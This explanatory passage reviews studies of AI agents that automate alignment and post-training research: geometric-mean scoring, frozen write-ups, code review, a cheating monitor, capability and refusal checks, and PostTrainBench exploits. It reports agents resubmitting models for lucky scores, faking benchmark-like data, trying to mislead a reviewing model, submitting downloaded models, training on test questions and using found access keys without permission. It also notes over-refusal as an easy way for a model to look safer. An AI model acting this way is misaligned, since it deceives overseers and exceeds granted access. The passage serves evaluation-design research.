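In August 2026, Chen, Wen and Kirchner applied a similar loop to ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with disguised harmful requests. They first published the study as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later version drops "reliably" from the title, limits the title's claim to "well-characterized" failures, and changes "preserving general capability" in the abstract to "largely preserving" it. The main results are the same in both versions.

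For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each method could train a small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU. The agents submitted the trained model instead of its predictions and never saw the test questions. This design prevents some of the exploits that agents had used in the weak-to-strong experiment, because the agents cannot look for patterns in the test questions.

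Three to five benchmarks measured each failure. On each one, the evaluator calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method had achieved:

closed = (new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

The starting score on one benchmark for made-up claims was 0.577, so a method that raised it to 0.75 would have closed about 41% of the gap to 1. The evaluator then combined the k benchmark results with a geometric mean, which is the kth root of their product. The table compares this with an ordinary average.

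| Share of the gap closed on three benchmarks | Average | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.07 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Combining benchmark results with a geometric mean, rather than an arithmetic mean, prevents a method from scoring well without improving on every benchmark. In one restricted search on sycophancy, the winning method closed 41% of the gap on one benchmark but only 1.5% on another, and its overall score was 6%.

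The second row shows a drawback of the geometric mean, which is very sensitive to noise when one result is near zero. Suppose a benchmark has 200 questions and an original score of 50%. One standard error is then about 3.5 points, or 7% of the gap. A method that achieves nothing on that benchmark but is lucky by one standard error moves from the first row to the second, and its overall score jumps from 0 to 0.38. This sensitivity makes resubmission more rewarding.

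Requiring several benchmarks did matter. When the researchers scored a team of agents on a single benchmark for hidden instructions in documents, the team's best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark. On two related benchmarks that the team had not used, the method closed 2% of the gap on one and widened it by 12% on the other. In a larger test, three teams each worked on a different benchmark of harmful requests. All three improved their scores on their own benchmark, but the average change on the others was close to zero.

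A plain geometric mean works badly with many measures, because one that barely moves can reduce the whole score to zero. For longer searches on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, the researchers scored ten behaviours at once. They took the geometric mean of only the behaviours that improved and multiplied it by the share that improved. Scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 then give 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6, the same as their average. Replacing the 0 with −0.5 would also give 0.6, so the formula does not penalise making a behaviour worse. A separate rule rejected any method that made a behaviour significantly worse.

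### Frozen write-ups, code review and a final audit

Before training, each agent had to write a short paper explaining the idea, data and settings behind its method. The system froze the paper before any results were available, so the agent could not invent a justification afterwards. Freezing the papers does not correct for choosing the best of about 150 methods, each with its own paper.

One reviewing model then read the code and rejected methods that used benchmark data or took training data from a stronger model. Another compared the code with the write-up and rejected methods that differed from their description or omitted an important detail. Approval applied only to the exact code reviewed, so any edit required a new review.

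The researchers also kept one benchmark per failure hidden from the agents, stored under a separate user account that only the evaluator could read. For all ten failures, the model trained with the method that had the best search score beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. The researchers then used the hidden benchmarks to choose among the leading methods, and tested the chosen ones with Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model invents scenarios and talks to the model under test. They had not used Petri results to select methods. Models trained with the chosen methods did better than the untrained models on almost every failure and conversation length.

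These tests are good evidence that the searches found real improvements, but they don't show that the top-ranked methods were better than the middle-ranked ones. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* reports Petri scores for methods at four points in the ranking, on a scale where lower is safer. For deception, a middle-ranked method scored 5.4, the winner 5.7 and the untrained model 7.5. For hidden instructions, the middle-ranked method scored 2.5, the winner 2.1 and the untrained model 8.7. The researchers suggest that the benchmarks or the small models may have reached a limit. Luck in the search scores would produce the same pattern by deciding much of the order among the leading methods. Four methods for each of two failures are too few to tell these explanations apart.

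The comparison with people is also unclear. Twenty-eight experienced researchers each had up to eight hours to propose a method, and the agents' best methods beat the best human ideas on all seven failures that people worked on. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues trained each human idea with three seeds, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. They acknowledge that taking the best score inflates the agents' result, and they do not treat the comparison as direct.

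In an additional experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 searched for training data to improve an early version of a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8. Its best attempt closed 65% of the safety gap, nearly as much as the released model's 72%. Petri scores guided this search, and the 65% is the best Petri result from more than 50 attempts, so a fair comparison with the released model requires a separate test.

### What the cheating monitor flagged

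After the searches, a language model read the records of all 1,601 attempts, including the agents' written reasoning, and a second model checked each suspicious case. They confirmed cheating in 39 attempts, or 2.4%. Some attempts fall into more than one category:

- In 26, the agent resubmitted the same model in the hope of a luckier score.
- In ten, the agent made training data that imitated a benchmark's format.
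- In eight, the agent tried to mislead the model that reviewed its proposal.

One agent called resubmission "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Only one of the 39 attempts reached the top three for its failure, and that one was a lucky rerun of a method that already worked well. No flagged attempt became a reported result.

The 2.4% covers only cheating the monitor detected. If the monitor missed half the attempts, the true rate would be about 5%. Chen and colleagues note that their agents did little to avoid detection, and that an agent that optimized its score more aggressively might tamper with the scoring or select favourable runs.

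A simple remedy for resubmission is for the evaluator to recognise code or model weights it has already scored and return the average of all their scores so far. The agent then gains nothing on average by resubmitting, and the search gets a more accurate score. An agent could get around this by changing an unimportant setting, so the evaluator should also retrain the leading methods with new seeds before it names a winner.

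### What the capability check could miss

Training a model to behave better can make it worse at other things, so the evaluator tested every model on 300 general-knowledge questions, 200 arithmetic problems and 200 prompts with precise instructions to follow. It rejected a method only if the trained model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lay entirely below the original model's interval.

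This rule lets large losses through. At an accuracy near 60%, the interval for 200 questions extends about 6.8 points on each side:

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.068

Two such intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are about 13.6 points apart, or about 11 points with 300 questions. Chen and colleagues give a similar range of 11 to 13 points, and say the check rules out a collapse but does not show that capability is unchanged. If a method lowered the true score on one of the 200-question tests by 10 points, it would still pass the check more than three-quarters of the time.

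The reported methods lost capability. All ten scored lower on following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each fall was small enough to pass on its own, but those five together are strong evidence of a real loss, because their average change is roughly four standard errors below zero. The true losses may be slightly larger than measured, since methods near the limit passed only if chance kept their measured loss within it.

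A better check would compare the two models question by question. If they disagree on 20% of 200 questions, a difference of about 6 points is statistically significant. The evaluator could also reverse the burden of proof and require evidence that the loss is smaller than, say, 3 points. With the same 20% disagreement, a harmless method would pass that test 80% of the time with about 1,400 questions. The general-knowledge benchmark has more than enough, at 14,042, but each question used adds to the time needed to evaluate every method.

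In the longer searches, the researchers rejected any method that significantly increased refusals of harmless requests, because the easiest way for a model to look safer is to refuse more. On the 32-billion-parameter model, this check contributed to 69 of 73 rejections. The highest-scoring method, at 48.0, failed the check. The best method that passed scored 21.6, and the lower end of its confidence interval for refusals was exactly at the limit. The winning method on the larger model passed by 0.001 on a ten-point scale. A search that selects only for safety tends to make the model worse on the checked measure by as much as the check permits, so the limit should be one that the designer would accept in the finished model.

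### An internal score that stopped tracking the external one

A-Evolve-Training describes a system developed at Amazon that worked on a public competition to improve a 30-billion-parameter Nvidia model at logical puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight agents started from the same human-written training code. One reran the baseline to measure noise, and the other seven tried different changes. Another agent then read all the results and rewrote the instructions for the next round, passing on successful settings. The winning code never replaced the starting code, which kept results comparable across rounds.

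The system used an internal test to compare methods and also received scores from the competition's public leaderboard.

| Round | Main aim | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human-written starting point | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | Improve basic settings | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | Combine the early gains | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | Raise the internal score | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | Find changes that should carry over | 0.89 | 0.86 |

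For two rounds, the internal and leaderboard scores rose together. In the third, the agents concentrated on equation puzzles, which looked like the model's weakest area, and raised its score there from about 0.65 to as much as 0.82. The overall internal score rose by nine points, but the leaderboard score rose by only one. In a follow-up test, the agents gave equation puzzles less weight in training. The internal score on those puzzles fell, but the leaderboard score did not. This result strengthens the explanation, because it shows that the equation score could move in either direction with little effect on the leaderboard score.

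The agent that wrote the instructions then stopped asking for higher internal scores. It instead asked for changes that might lower those scores but improve the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the types of puzzle in the training data. The final score of 0.86 was one point below the best human entry and ranked eighth of roughly 4,000 entries on 1 June 2026.

Shi and colleagues attribute the change of policy to the system's discovery that its own measure had become misleading. The system deserves some credit for finding which puzzles caused the problem. But its instructions, which it could not change, already said that the leaderboard was the authority and that the gap between the two scores was a signal to watch, so people had told it in advance which score to trust.

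The leaderboard score was also part of the search, because the system read it after every round. Shi and colleagues call the 0.86 a held-out score, but it resembles the validation scores described earlier more than a final test score. A one-point gain could also be noise. With 1,000 questions, for example, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 1.1 points. The campaign ran only once, so it cannot show whether the new policy caused the last improvement.

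When agents in the same framework evolved agent programs instead of training code, gains on one set of tasks did not always match gains on another. *RSIHub* (2026) compares several such methods and divides the tasks into one set for the search, one for accepting changes and one that is sealed. In one comparison, A-Evolve improved the most on the search tasks, by 7.9 points, but did not improve on the tasks used for accepting changes. On the sealed tasks, it tied with another method that had improved less on the search tasks.

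### Borrowed models and test data on PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether agents can carry out post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into a useful assistant. An agent receives a raw model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one GPU. The full test covers 28 combinations of four models and seven benchmarks, in areas such as mathematics, coding and health. In the first results, from March 2026, the best agent averaged 23.2%, compared with 51.1% for the developers' own finished versions of the models.

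Because of that difference, an agent could more than double its score by downloading the finished version and submitting it as its own work, and some did. Others trained on the test questions. Some found access keys for commercial AI services and used them without permission to generate training data.

Each of these exploits needs a different check. A downloaded model has almost the same weights as a public one, so the evaluator can detect it by comparing every submission's weights with those of known models. The evaluator can also search the training data for test questions, though reworded copies are harder to find. The agent's environment should not contain access keys that the agent has no permission to use.

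The March scores are already dated. *TrainExplorer* (2026) compares newer agents, including ones that run Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, on the same 28 combinations. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes several systems that raise scores on the benchmark by adding structure to the agent's work. One of them, AutoTrainess, gives the agent explicit workflows for planning, data preparation, training, evaluation and logging. Such workflows give evaluators clear points at which to inspect the data and the model. However, a higher score from such a system is convincing only if someone has also checked for borrowed models and test questions.

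### Telling failed transfer from gaming

A method that fails on a new task has not necessarily gamed the old one. In the weak-to-strong experiment, the agents' second method failed on code because it needed a strong model with good initial guesses, but it was legitimate where that condition held. The production test may have failed for a similar reason.

A transfer test can also fail to detect gaming. Wen and colleagues found that shortcuts on the mathematics and coding tasks still worked on test questions from harder sources, because the researchers had built the harder tests in the same way as the easier ones and the same patterns were present. A downloaded model would transfer even better because it is a good model, and its score is misleading only as a measure of the agent's training method.

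| Result | What happens on a new test | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Method that needs good initial guesses | Works on mathematics, fails on code | Limited transfer |
| Marking the most frequent answer as correct | Works on harder problems collected the same way | Gaming |
| Submitting a downloaded model | Works wherever that model is good | Gaming, if the aim is to find a training method |
| Reporting the best of many seeds | The model keeps part of its lead, but a rerun of the method loses it | Gaming, if the claim is about the method |

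To tell these apart, a designer has to change the feature that the suspected shortcut depends on. For the mathematics task, the evaluator could show each solution without the other solutions to the same problem. A method that judges the solution would keep most of its accuracy, but one that counts answers would no longer work. For a suspected lucky seed, someone can retrain the method from its write-up with several new seeds. If the average score stays close to the reported score on the original task but falls on a different task, the original result still stands, but the method is narrow.
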